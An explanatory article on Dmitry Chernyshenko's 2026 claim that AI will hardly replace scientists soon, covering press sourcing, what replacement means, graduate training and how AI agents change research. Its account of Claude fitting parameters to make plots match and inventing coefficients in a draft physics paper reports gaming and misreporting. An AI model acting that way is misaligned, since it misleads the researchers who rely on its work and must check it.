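# Dmitry Chernyshenko's claim that AI is unlikely to replace scientists soon

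## What Chernyshenko said at AI Journey

On Saturday, 28 November 2026, Dmitry Chernyshenko, a deputy prime minister of Russia, told an audience in Moscow that artificial intelligence (AI) "will hardly replace the scientist very soon". He was speaking at AI Journey, a yearly conference that the Russian bank Sber runs. He immediately added that AI is already changing how research works.

The fullest account of his words is *Чернышенко рассказал, заменит ли ИИ ученых* ("Chernyshenko told whether AI will replace scientists", 2026), a short item from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. It quotes two sentences. The first contains the forecast that AI is unlikely to replace scientists soon, which Chernyshenko presented as common ground ("we all understand"). In the second he said that "powerful models with agentic scenarios" already substantially change "the mechanics of scientific search".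 The agency also reports him saying that the main trend of 2026 is "AI as a co-author of scientific discoveries" and that scientists have actively begun to use the technical tools in their work. Apart from the forecast about replacement, his remarks describe what he took to be happening already.

### Models, agents and benchmarks

In AI, a model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training rather than from rules written out by a programmer. Developers feed it enormous amounts of data, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until the output comes close to what the developers want. The models relevant to Chernyshenko's remark mostly process and produce text and computer code. An exchange with one can be as short as a typed question and an answer.

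An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to their results. Suppose a biologist wants to know whether a certain gene is more active in diseased tissue than in healthy tissue. A model on its own can suggest an analysis and write the code for it. An agent can also download the data, run the code, fix it if it crashes, and continue until it has produced a chart and a written summary. Chernyshenko's phrase "agentic scenarios" (агентные сценарии) has no fixed technical definition. In Russian discussions of software, "scenario" often means a way of using a product, so he most likely meant any setup in which a model works as an agent.

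Chernyshenko did not mention benchmarks, but anyone who tries to check a claim like his will soon encounter them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same tasks to different models, and sometimes to human experts, and compare the results. A simple benchmark might consist of 500 exam questions, scored by the share a model answers correctly. A harder one might require the model to find and fix a fault in real software. Benchmarks are widely used because they put a number on progress. Their weakness is that the people who choose the tasks tend to pick ones that are easy to score, while much of a scientist's work is hard to score, such as deciding to drop a project or to trust a colleague's odd measurement.

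### The speaker and his office

Chernyshenko has been a deputy prime minister since January 2020. He was previously known as a manager, mainly for heading the organising committee for the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. He oversees science and higher education, among other fields, and that work often involves AI.

In November 2025 he opened the science day of that year's AI Journey. He told the audience that Russia had selected 13 AI research teams under a federal project, according to *Russia selected 13 research teams as part of federal project*, a report from TASS, another state news agency. The Economic Development Ministry runs the selection competitions. HSE, a Moscow university with its own AI research centre, describes a further AI Journey session, which Chernyshenko led and where Russian centres presented their achievements. There he described support for research and development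 as a primary goal of the national AI strategy. In a statement that HSE also published, he said that the government had set up AI research centres and started training scientists there to adapt generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) to the needs of various industries. In October 2026, a month before the speech, he stressed that the programme of the sixth Congress of Young Scientists should include the results of bringing AI into science, according to a press release, Vedomosti's *Дмитрий Чернышенко отметил важность включения в программу VI Конгресса молодых ученых* (2026).

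Chernyshenko promotes AI in laboratories and is also politically responsible for the people who work in them, so he has a stake in saying both that AI is transforming research and that the researchers will stay. His office lends the forecast little weight because he would have had reason to say much the same thing whatever the evidence looked like, though this is not evidence that the forecast is wrong.

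### The conference and the date

Sber has held AI Journey since 2019, and the president traditionally attends, according to *普京提议更新面向2036年的国家人工智能战略* (2026), an article from the Chinese-language service of the Russian state agency Sputnik. The agency describes the event as one of the platforms for presenting results in AI technology. The 2026 edition ran from 26 to 28 November at Sber's headquarters. Participants discussed practical experience with AI, its influence on the economy and society, and the prospects for scientific discovery. Vladimir Putin attended on the first day and proposed updating the national AI strategy, which runs to 2036.

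Chernyshenko opened the programme on the second day, 27 November. He confirmed that the government would update the strategy and cited its 2030 target of at least 11.2 trillion roubles in cumulative extra GDP from the use of AI, as the business news agency Prime reported in *Чернышенко анонсировал актуализацию стратегии развития ИИ в России* (2026). He spoke again on the third day.

Chernyshenko appeared on two consecutive days, but he probably made the remark about scientists on the second, Saturday 28 November. RIA Novosti's report is datelined 27 November, which is probably an error, since the agency published it at 11:38 on the 28th. RIA Novosti's *Чернышенко раскрыл, сколько решений в ИИ разработано в России* (2026), which covers the same speech and appeared seven minutes earlier, has the same mismatch. The best evidence for the 28th comes from Interfax, a separate agency. Its *В России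 зарегистрировано около 30 решений в сфере ИИ* (2026) quotes the same passage about Russian software as RIA's second item and places the speech "on Saturday". Other outlets published their items within minutes of one another that same morning, as one would expect during a speech.

The remark about scientists was a small part of Chernyshenko's Saturday speech, which was largely about Russian AI, judging by agency coverage. He said that the country's research centres had registered about 30 software solutions, that companies were already using them, and that Russia had experience of international work on the technology. One would not expect a detailed forecast about the future of a profession in a speech of this kind at a bank's showcase.

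### How the press carried the remark

Nearly all the coverage of the forecast goes back to RIA Novosti. The state-funded broadcaster RT credits the agency for the quotation in *Чернышенко оценил возможность замены учёных искусственным интеллектом* (2026). Kashevarova's *Чернышенко рассказал, заменит ли ИИ ученых* (2026), on the state television site Vesti, does not credit the agency for the text, but its quotation has the same wording, including an ungrammatical "and" in the first sentence that looks like a slip of the tongue or a transcription error. RT removed the "and". Both outlets published about ten minutes before the item appeared on RIA Novosti's website, presumably because the agency sends its text to subscribers first.

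The news site Life.ru published a looser version an hour later, *Чернышенко заявил, что ИИ вряд ли скоро заменит учёных* (2026). Interfax covered the speech independently and omitted the remark on scientists. The radio station Govorit Moskva, which took its report from Interfax, also omitted it in *В исследовательских центрах РФ зарегистрировано около 30 решений в сфере ИИ*.

| Outlet | Time on 28 November | The forecast about scientists | AI as co-author |
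|---|---|---|---|
| RT | 11:27 | Both sentences in quotation marks, slightly tidied | The main trend of the year |
| Kashevarova | 11:28 | Both sentences in quotation marks | The main trend of 2026 |
| RIA Novosti | 11:38 | Both sentences in quotation marks | The main trend of 2026 |
| Interfax | 11:59 | Absent | Absent |
| Life.ru | 12:41 | Paraphrase with "fully"; only the sentence on agents in quotation marks | One of the main technological trends of the year |

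Life.ru paraphrased Chernyshenko as saying that AI will hardly be able to "fully" replace scientists in the near future, but the quotation at RIA Novosti does not include "fully". The word makes the claim much harder to refute. If AI took over nine in ten research posts, it would still not have fully replaced scientists, but most people would probably say that the forecast without "fully" had been proved wrong. Since the word appears only in a journalist's paraphrase, Chernyshenko's forecast should be judged without it.

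Life.ru also attributes to him, without quotation marks, the view that talk of soon replacing humans in science is premature. This may be a second paraphrase of the forecast. But "premature" suggests that the time for such talk will come, and in the quotation he makes no claim about what happens later.

RIA Novosti's own item made a smaller change to Chernyshenko's wording. He said совсем скоро ("very soon" or "quite soon"), but the headline drops the "very", and the opening line has "in the near future". Each change slightly lengthens the period the forecast covers. The agency was also imprecise with a number in its other item from the speech, where the headline has "more than 30" software solutions but the quotation from Chernyshenko has "about 30".

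These reports are hard to verify because the four outlets that carried the remark amount to a single source, and a brief search in early December 2026 found no government page with the remark, no transcript and no recording. The outlets are also close to the state. Rossiya Segodnya, a state enterprise, owns RIA Novosti, Vesti belongs to the state broadcasting company, and Life.ru receives financial support from the digital ministry. Still, nothing suggests that RIA Novosti misquoted a deputy prime minister, and its version of the passage on software matches Interfax's almost exactly, which suggests that it transcribed the speech carefully.

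### What the remark leaves open

None of the reports gives a date or a probability for the prediction. "Very soon" could cover the next year or the next ten, so people who disagree sharply about the future of AI could all accept the sentence. The Russian навряд ли, like the English "hardly" or "unlikely", is also imprecise, and a speaker could use it for a chance of one in fifty or one in four.

He also did not explain what he meant by replacement. His singular, "the scientist", makes it sound as if a machine would take one person's place. But a research institute could also do the same work with half as many scientists, without a machine taking over any particular person's role. It is unclear from the quotation whether he would count that as replacement.

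In the published part of the speech, Chernyshenko gives no reason for his forecast. His first quoted sentence opens with "But", so he was answering or qualifying something he had just said. No report includes that earlier remark, and he may have given a reason there. In the sentence after the forecast, he describes how much change the agents have already brought, which if anything counts against the forecast. Other people have argued at length that AI will not replace scientists soon, but it is unclear whether Chernyshenko had any of their arguments in mind.

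## What it would mean to replace a scientist

When people say that AI will replace scientists, they may mean any of three things. AI may take over one of a scientist's tasks, such as cleaning a data set. It may take over the scientist's whole role, so that the work no longer needs a person. Or an institute may stop paying for a scientist's post. "Replacement" best describes the second meaning, since a scientist who hands over one task is still a scientist, and institutes cut posts for many reasons.

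### Tasks, roles and posts

A doctoral student might have a year to measure how strongly galaxies cluster, using public data from a sky survey. She would have to clean the data, write the analysis code, estimate the uncertainties and write a paper. She would also have to notice when a result looks wrong, decide whether to trust it, and explain her choices to her supervisor and the referees.

If an AI agent writes all of an astronomer's code, it may be doing the largest task in her project. But she still chooses which galaxies to leave out and defends the result, so she keeps both her role as a scientist and her job.

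Now suppose the agent does everything, including noticing the suspicious result and satisfying the referees, and nobody in the group needs to follow the details. AI has then taken over her role and all the tasks in it. She may still keep her post, because a grant pays her stipend for another three years or the university wants to train people.

In a different department, a supervisor who used to take on three students finds that one student using AI agents can do the same analyses, so the next year he advertises only one place. Two posts have gone, although a person still makes every judgement in the project. Posts can also disappear for reasons unrelated to AI. *The Last Astronomers* (Sokol, 2026), a feature in *Science*, describes astrophysics in the United States as already under threat from sharp funding cuts.

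Making scientists more productive does not always reduce their number. If 12 scientists each learn to do the work of three, their funder needs only 4 of them to get the same amount of research as before, but all 12 to get three times as much. (The threefold gain is only an illustration, and scientists have so far reported much smaller time savings.) There is enough to study. In *Why do we do astrophysics?*, a paper about what language models mean for his field, Hogg (2026) remarks that every astrophysicist has more ideas for projects than time. But funders decide how many of those ideas to pay for, and they could spend the savings on computing instead of salaries.

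Astronomy has lost a category of job before. In the late 19th century, photography gave observatories far more data than astronomers could examine, and Harvard hired women as "computers" to study the glass plates. Sokol recounts that one of their successors, Muriel Mussells Seyfert, found 431 galaxies at the centre of a single cluster on a plate from 1934. Machines later took over this work and the job of human computer disappeared, but observatories kept employing astronomers.

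### Putin on junior and mid-level staff

Two days before Chernyshenko's remark, Vladimir Putin told the same conference that AI agents and autonomous systems were already replacing junior employees in "a whole range of areas" and would replace mid-level staff in the "foreseeable future". He expected a need for people with new skills, including some who could manage whole teams of agents, RIA Novosti reported. According to another RIA Novosti item, he also said that almost everyone would have to learn to cooperate with autonomous systems. People had to be able to set AI "complex, non-standard tasks" and discover new knowledge with its help, rather than resort to "thoughtless delegation". He had been blunter in May at an economic forum in Kazakhstan, saying that entire professions might disappear and calling the process "irreversible and inevitable", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Vladimir Putin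 Now Warns AI Will Wipe Out Entire Professions*.

It may look as though the deputy prime minister contradicted his president. Whether he did depends on what each of them meant by replacing.

If by replacing a scientist they meant taking over some of a scientist's tasks, they agreed that AI is already doing this. But Chernyshenko can hardly have meant that, because his forecast would have been false when he made it. In his next sentence he said that agents were already changing how research works.

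If they meant roles, their statements may conflict. In the reported passages, Putin did not name science as one of his areas. If he meant to include it, he contradicts Chernyshenko, because "junior research fellow" is a formal rank in Russian institutes and the people who hold it are scientists by any ordinary standard. AI cannot already be replacing them and also be unlikely to replace scientists very soon. Putin's forecast about mid-level staff is easier to reconcile with Chernyshenko's claim, because the "foreseeable future" could mean ten years and Chernyshenko spoke only about the very near future.

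Putin's remarks make most sense as a forecast about jobs. The kind of worker he described could be a laboratory head who sets difficult tasks for a team of AI agents in place of six junior colleagues. Chernyshenko's forecast would still hold in that case, because a scientist runs the laboratory. The two men disagree about jobs only if Chernyshenko meant to tell scientists that theirs were safe, and a junior researcher in the audience could easily have understood him that way.

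RIA Novosti's headlines make the disagreement look larger than it was. The agency dropped Chernyshenko's "very", and it wrote in its headline on Putin that agents would "soon" replace mid-level specialists, although the quotation does not include "soon".

Putin's claim that AI is already replacing junior staff has some support from labour statistics. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, meaning those with many tasks that AI can do, was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly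 fallen. This is what one would expect if employers kept their staff and hired fewer beginners.

Neither study looks at scientists specifically. Most future scientists are still students at 22 to 25, and the number of doctoral places depends largely on grants and university budgets. A gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI also doesn't prove that AI caused it, since something else, such as the end of a hiring boom in software, may have affected the more exposed jobs. The studies make it plausible that junior research posts are at risk, but they are weak evidence that anyone has lost one.

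### Does science need people in principle?

Some people think that AI could never replace scientists, however good it became. They argue, roughly, that science needs someone to ask why, to understand the answer and to take responsibility for the result, and that only human beings can do these things. Chernyshenko does not make this argument. It is pieced together from several authors, none of whom gives it in quite this form.

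*Why AI is not replacing scientists* (Fullerton, 2026), published on the University of Waterloo's news site, reports the views of three postdoctoral fellows at the Canadian university. They hold that scientific discovery rests on asking questions and designing experiments to answer them, and that this role of a scientist "will never change". Yet models already propose research questions. Denario, a system of AI agents built for research, searches journals, comes up with ideas and carries out the analyses. Sokol describes some of the resulting papers as obviously goofy and others as plausible. Models may ask worse questions than people do, but the quality of their questions can improve.

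Even if only people could ask research questions, the person asking need not be a scientist. A health ministry can want to know why a disease is spreading and leave the research to others. Hogg points out that Jim Simons, who ran a hedge fund and paid for research institutes, is partly responsible for more results in physics and astronomy than any astrophysicist. A rich patron who wants answers could just as well pay for AI agents.

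The Waterloo fellows say that grasping why something happens is "a uniquely human experience". If they mean the feeling of something falling into place, models may well lack it, but it is unclear why science should need that feeling. If they mean an ability, such as explaining a result and predicting what would happen under different conditions, researchers can test whether a model has it rather than assume that only humans do.

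Walker (2025), in *The Death Of The Scientist*, makes a more careful argument. Walker, an astrobiologist at Arizona State University, grants that if science is just a method (observe, form a hypothesis, test it, analyse the results), automation "seems inevitable". But she doubts that science is just a method, and cites the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who argued that there is no universal scientific method. Her main example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It learned from more than 150,000 structures that people had determined by experiment, and it can predict over 200 million. It does not explain the physics of protein folding, and it needs additional data for proteins made of unusual building blocks.

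This is good evidence that something can be predicted without being explained, but weaker evidence that science needs people. Biologists use AlphaFold's predictions without an explanation of the folding, just as doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. A human scientist would be missing the same data as AlphaFold, and an agent with access to a laboratory could collect them. People can also understand discoveries they didn't make, as physics students do when they learn relativity. If AI made the discoveries and explained them well, people would still understand the science, but they would learn it by reading instead of discovering it themselves.

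That leaves responsibility. Hosseini (2026), in *Does science need autonomous AI?*, a newspaper commentary, warns that people may find the results of autonomous tools hard to evaluate, attribute or trust, because they cannot see how the tools reached their decisions. Hogg makes a related point about trust: the people who write astronomy software have careers and reputations to lose, while a model has neither. This seems right about present models. But it shows only that some person or organisation must stand behind a result, as a manufacturer stands behind a medical device. One professor could sign for fifty projects that agents carried out, which would satisfy the demand and leave very few posts. (Journals have their own rules about who answers for a paper.)

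The obvious reply is that the professor could not honestly sign for work she had no time or skill to check. This works as long as checking takes expertise that models lack. But this part of the argument then depends on what models can do in a given year, although the argument was supposed to hold however good they became.

Hosseini also reports that some experts think research by autonomous tools may not be science, because science has traditionally been a human activity that serves human interests. One can define the word that way, but the definition would not stop a university from replacing its physics department with AI agents. Hosseini himself recommends using AI to check and strengthen the work of human scientists ("AI in the loop"), whereas others want humans to check the work of AI. If laboratories followed this advice, scientists would keep their role because people had chosen to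 keep them in it, but the advice gives little help with predicting whether laboratories will follow it.

At most, the argument shows that people must set the aims and that someone must answer for the results. It doesn't show that science needs human scientists in principle. It also has little to do with jobs. Fullerton reports that the Waterloo fellows, when asked whether AI will take jobs from future scientists, said it automates repetitive tasks and leaves more time for hypotheses and experiments. That answer is about tasks, and it could be true even if a department needed one student where it used to need three.

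### How young scientists would learn

Astrophysicists worry about a more practical problem, that AI will take away the work young researchers learn from. In September 2025 a guest speaker at New York University had Denario produce papers on the screen behind him while he talked. He told the audience, mostly graduate students, that tools like this meant graduate students were no longer needed. After the lecture one of the students, Matthew Daunt, told David Hogg, an astrophysicist at the university, "I'm not cattle." Daunt told Sokol that the speaker's comment annoyed him and that even the best of the papers did not look very useful.

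The incident led Hogg to write the paper behind much of the later press coverage. Hogg argues that reading and taking classes are not enough to enter the profession, and that a student has to do something new and write it up. He adds that a supervisor should give students work because it benefits the students, drawing on Kant's principle that people are ends and never merely means. A medical researcher could object that a cure found sooner is worth more than a student's education. Hogg thinks astrophysicists cannot say this, because nothing practical depends on whether the universe is 13.77 or 13.79 billion years old.

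He then considers a policy he calls "let-them-cook", under which models design, carry out and publish projects freely. He estimates that a model could finish a project about 100,000 times as fast as a capable team, in minutes rather than months, and that American astronomers have enough hardware to run about 10,000 copies. Together, the copies would produce a billion times the output of one human. People could do little except read, so they would stop becoming astrophysicists, and astrophysics would end as a human activity. Hogg is equally opposed to a ban, which he thinks would need constant policing and violate academic freedom.

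The billion should not be taken as a forecast. Hogg doubts that a billion good project ideas arise in a year, and he assumes that models will become as good as people at data science, though he thought they produced "only slop" when he wrote in early 2026. *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models* (2026), a reply to his paper, argues that many of the alarming scenarios come from confusing doing astrophysics with writing papers. This is a fair objection to the calculation, which counts papers, but it does not address the worry about training, that a student can produce papers without learning to do astrophysics.

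The cosmologist Minas Karamanis develops that worry in *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), a post on the blog Ergosphere. He imagines two doctoral students with similar data analysis projects. Alice reads the papers, gets confused, writes bad code and slowly fixes it. Bob has an agent summarise the papers, debug the code and write the text. After a year each has one decent publication, and no hiring committee could tell them apart. But Alice can now look at a plot and sense that something is wrong, while Bob is still a beginner without his agent.

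Alice and Bob are invented, so they prove nothing about real students. Karamanis also discusses a real case, which is better evidence. The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised Anthropic's model Claude through a theoretical calculation and had a publishable paper in two weeks instead of a year. Claude's first full draft looked professional but was wrong. Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match and invented coefficients. Schwartz caught the errors because he had done similar calculations by hand for decades. Karamanis concludes that stronger models will still need such supervisors. The case does not establish this, since a model that stopped making these errors would need less supervision. But as long as models make them, supervisors need to be able to catch them, which Bob could not do.

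There is little direct evidence on learning. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (2026), a guide for astronomers, cites 2025 research suggesting that people engage less with their material when they write with tools like ChatGPT. But writing is only part of what Alice learned, and people who engage less may still learn the skill.

Not every astrophysicist thinks the old way of learning deserves protection. Cecilia Garraffo, who leads the AI group at the Center for Astrophysics in Massachusetts, told Sokol that if tools reach the truth faster, astronomers should use them. Holding answers back so that people can feel they discovered them struck her as "very narcissistic, in a way". *Large language models are not the problem* (2026) distinguishes automating astrophysics from giving astrophysicists better tools for their own thinking. It proposes that authors should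 be able to explain and defend any analysis in their papers, whatever tools they used. The rule is sensible, and it would catch Bob if someone questioned him in person.

It might be hard to keep to. According to Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?*, so many computer science papers are in circulation that reading them carefully has become harder and submitting more has begun to look rational. Supervisors also have reasons to bypass students. Rafael Martínez-Galarza, Garraffo's deputy, admitted to Sokol that he could turn much of what he discusses with students into a prompt and get the results faster. He had not wanted to say so in front of them, and was not sure he wanted to work that way.

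If many supervisors did, scientists would keep their role for now, but fewer people each year would learn to fill it. The shortage would take a long time to show, because scientists who trained before the agents arrived will be running laboratories for decades. Chernyshenko's forecast could therefore come true even while universities were training too few scientists to keep AI from taking over the role later.

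## How agents change the steps of research

The "agentic scenarios" Chernyshenko mentioned mainly change who moves a project from one step to the next. With a chatbot, the scientist does this, but an agent can continue by itself, sometimes for hours before anyone looks at the work.

A biologist might want to know whether a drug that doctors already prescribe for another disease also slows the growth of leukaemia cells. She would have to read the literature, choose a drug, design a test, run it, analyse the data and write a paper. Two AI systems cover much of this work. Kosmos searches literature and analyses data, and Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses.

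### Reading and forming a hypothesis

Kosmos receives an objective and a data set, such as measurements of gene activity in leukaemia cells. It then works for up to 12 hours, alternating between reading papers, analysing data and proposing hypotheses. According to *Kosmos* (2025), the paper that introduced it, Kosmos reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code in an average run. A person who spent 20 minutes on each paper would need 500 hours to read them. Kosmos then returns a report in which every statement cites a paper or a piece of code.

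Earlier agents lost coherence after a limited number of actions. Kosmos gets further because its literature agent and its data agent share what its developers call a structured world model, roughly a common record of what the system has found so far. The developers highlight seven discoveries. Three of them match findings in other scientists' manuscripts that Kosmos did not open during the run, which is a sensible test because the answer is known. (Some of these manuscripts were public preprints, so the underlying model may have seen them in training.)

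The biologist can use the citations to find the sources, but she still has to check them. A paper may exist but not support the sentence that cites it, or the paper itself may be wrong. She can check twenty references in an afternoon, but nobody will check 1,500.

Her next step is to pick a drug, and Co-Scientist has done something very close to the invented project. It takes a research goal and returns hypotheses for people to test. In its published validation, it proposed existing drugs and drug combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of AI systems that act in laboratories, notes that expert scientists guided this work and decided which candidates to test. The tests, on cells grown in a dish, supported the hypotheses, but drugs that work in such tests often fail in patients.

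Hypotheses can also be correct but uninteresting. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026), the Harvard physicist who caught Anthropic's model Claude inventing coefficients, describes working with Claude to build a toolkit for exact calculations. Claude found that similar calculations turn up in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of these connections were technically right but of little scientific interest until specialists steered the work towards questions that mattered in their fields.

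How much of this step scientists leave to AI seems to depend on how far along they are. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Scientists who were still exploring often asked the model what to investigate. Once they were working on a specific research question, they usually brought their own idea and asked the model to refine or judge it.

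### Designing and running the test

To design a test, an agent needs the hypothesis, some background knowledge and a list of the laboratory's materials and equipment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says the agent should return a protocol whose possible outcomes distinguish the hypothesis from its rivals. Suppose the agent proposes testing a leukaemia drug by adding it to leukaemia cells and counting the survivors. If most of the cells die, the drug may be attacking leukaemia specifically, or it may be poisonous to any cell. A better protocol would also give the same dose to healthy cells.

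A current model would probably propose healthy cells as a control, since textbooks describe many such controls. It is more likely to fail when no standard method fits the question. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* finds that present systems generally recombine procedures from their documentation or training data, and that all are limited to certain classes of experiment.

Most agents stop at the next step, and people take over. The biologist or a technician thaws the cells, adds the drug and waits. If the drug has no effect, someone has to work out whether the hypothesis is wrong or the experiment failed, perhaps because the drug had degraded in the freezer. An agent that sees only a table of cell counts will struggle to tell the difference. A person who remembers that the freezer broke down last month has a better chance, though a laboratory could also give the agent a log of freezer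 temperatures.

Software described as an AI scientist may not have done any experiments. BioDiscoveryAgent, for example, chooses which genes to disturb in a cell, and its benchmark scores those choices against data that other people had already collected. This is a reasonable way to measure the choices, but it does not show that the agent could produce a new result in a laboratory.

### Analysing the data and writing up

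Analysing the cell counts is a familiar task for an agent. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) lists several tools for this step, including AutoBA, which needs only the data and a goal to select the software, write the code and run it. Commercial products now bundle such abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists* (2026) announced an app in which a coordinating agent can use more than 60 prepared skills and connections to databases. The app records how it produced each output so scientists can repeat the analysis.

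The danger at this step is that an agent that tries hundreds of analyses will find some impressive correlations by luck and describe them confidently. *When AI Does Science* (2025), an outside evaluation of Kosmos in radiation biology, therefore treated the system's findings as hypotheses and compared them with null models, which are simple baselines without the claimed effect. For example, one could test a claim that 12 genes predict how cells respond to a drug by checking whether 12 randomly chosen genes predict it just as well. The evaluators concluded that systems like Kosmos are promising tools but warned that fluent text can pass for careful reasoning.

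Writing the paper is the easiest step to hand over. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) describes The AI Scientist, a system that picks a topic in machine learning, writes and runs the code, and drafts a manuscript. Its second version explores several hypotheses in parallel and drops the weaker ones. Machine learning suits such a system because the experiments are programs. The biologist's agent would not have handled the cells it was writing about, so it would rely on notes from the bench. If those notes left out the broken freezer, the paper would too.

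### OpenAI's protein designs

Four days before Chernyshenko's remark, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published an example that covers most of these steps. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and many medicines work by binding to a target protein in the body. Biologists usually design new proteins with specialised models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that its general-purpose models can do part of this job by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets.

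In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five human proteins and had to design small proteins that would bind to them. For one target, the model first suggested how the two proteins might fit together and then wrote code to explore shapes that would allow that fit, according to Phoenix's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. The specialised model SolubleMPNN then assigned the amino acids, and two others, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, filtered the candidates. OpenAI's partner Onava built 322 of the designs and measured whether they bound.

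Thirty-five of the designs were hits, or 10.9%. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 18 of the hits were for IL-17A and only one was for TrkA. The method produced at least one hit for every target, but the evidence that it works for TrkA is a single design.

The result is impressive for a model that OpenAI did not build for biology, but it is hard to say how much of the hit rate is due to GPT-6.2. A laboratory cannot make a protein from its shape alone, and a specialised model supplied the amino acids. The filters also removed designs that would probably have failed, which raises the share of hits among those that Onava built.

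GPT-6.2 did much better in a different set of tests, where it wrote the amino-acid sequences itself. For one target, 85% of its designs bound, and for another, 62% did. When it rewrote the binding parts of antibodies, 128 of 182 variants of one kind and 179 of 272 of another still bound their targets. These problems are easier because the model starts from a known structure. OpenAI's best internal model scored 0.38 at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while ESMFold2 scored 0.93.

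Specialised tools may still do better at the main task too. Phoenix points out that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a hit rate of 19%, though the comparison is rough because the targets were different. In August 2026 Anthropic took another approach and let Claude operate the specialised models itself. Vonk (2026), in *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab*, reports that two outside laboratories tested 1,320 of the resulting designs and 354 (27%) bound, with at least one success for 14 of 15 targets.

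Horsman (2026) notes in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that Claude was given about 30,000 tokens (roughly 20,000 words) of instructions on how to run a protein-design campaign, including which tools to use when and which scores to trust. He sees the advance as letting people who are not protein designers run such a campaign in plain language. On that reading, the agent took over a specialist's routine, but only after someone had written it down.

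Neither company has shown that its proteins do anything useful once they attach. OpenAI's preprint gives no data on potency or toxicity, and the company calls the work a proof of concept. Testing whether a protein works as a medicine would take far more laboratory work than the binding tests did, followed by trials in patients.

### What scientists use and what they save

Most scientists use AI for more ordinary tasks. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), data analysis made up 34% of sessions in the ordinary Claude app and writing made up 32%. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, data analysis made up 48%. Researchers seldom used Claude to generate ideas or collect data, the two tasks they rated most important in an accompanying survey, and they barely used it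 for physical work. At OpenAI, Liao and colleagues found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages.

Scientists also stay involved. In the ChatGPT data, they followed up on about a third of requests, for example by asking the model to check or revise its answer, and did so more often when the request needed more expertise. The other two thirds are hard to interpret because some answers were presumably good enough, while some scientists may have given up or checked the answer elsewhere.

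The best figures on time saved come from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of this time back into research. For someone who works 45 hours a week, that means doing the same work in about 38 hours, or about 18% faster.

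These are the scientists' own estimates, and nobody timed them. Google also sells AI. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited respondents through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users. The average for all scientists could well be lower. It is also unclear how fully the seven hours account for time spent checking AI outputs. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

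About 41% of the scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. AI would have these effects if it sped up thinking of ideas more than testing them. But a backlog can also grow because a laboratory has lost money or staff, and the survey can't rule that out.

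A longer list of hypotheses is useful only if the hypotheses are good. Codreanu said in an interview (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*) that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected many were worth considering. About half of the respondents also said AI pushed them towards safer projects. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

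### Why the slowest step matters

In the survey by Liao and colleagues, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it completes research tasks faster. How much faster tasks speed up a whole project depends on how much of the project they make up. Let p be the share of the work that AI speeds up and s the factor by which it does so. The speed-up of the whole project is then

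S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The term 1 − p is the time for work that takes as long as before, and p/s is the reduced time for the rest.

Suppose that the leukaemia project takes 100 days without AI, 40 at a desk and 60 in the laboratory, so p is 0.4. If agents make the desk work ten times faster, the 40 days become 4 and the project takes 64 days, a speed-up of about 1.56. Eliminating those last 4 days of desk work would still leave 60 days in the laboratory, so faster desk work alone cannot give a speed-up of more than 100/60, or about 1.67.

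If the biologist spends a quarter of the 36 saved days checking the agents' work, the project takes 73 days and the speed-up falls to 1.37.

In mathematics p is close to 1. A mathematician who can hand 98 of 100 days' work to an agent that is ten times faster will finish in about 12 days, a speed-up of 8.5. Computers can also check formal proofs quickly, which helps to explain why AI's most famous scientific results of 2026 are proofs. In other computational fields p is nearly as high, because researchers can test ideas on a computer, though they may have to wait for large simulations or good data.

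Anthropic's report makes a similar estimate with an economic model. In statistics and computer science, AI's current abilities could roughly double research output, and automating every step that is not physical could multiply it by at most 15 or 16. The report presents these as scenarios that depend on its assumptions, not as forecasts. In the simpler formula above, a ceiling of 16 would mean AI could speed up about 94% of the work.

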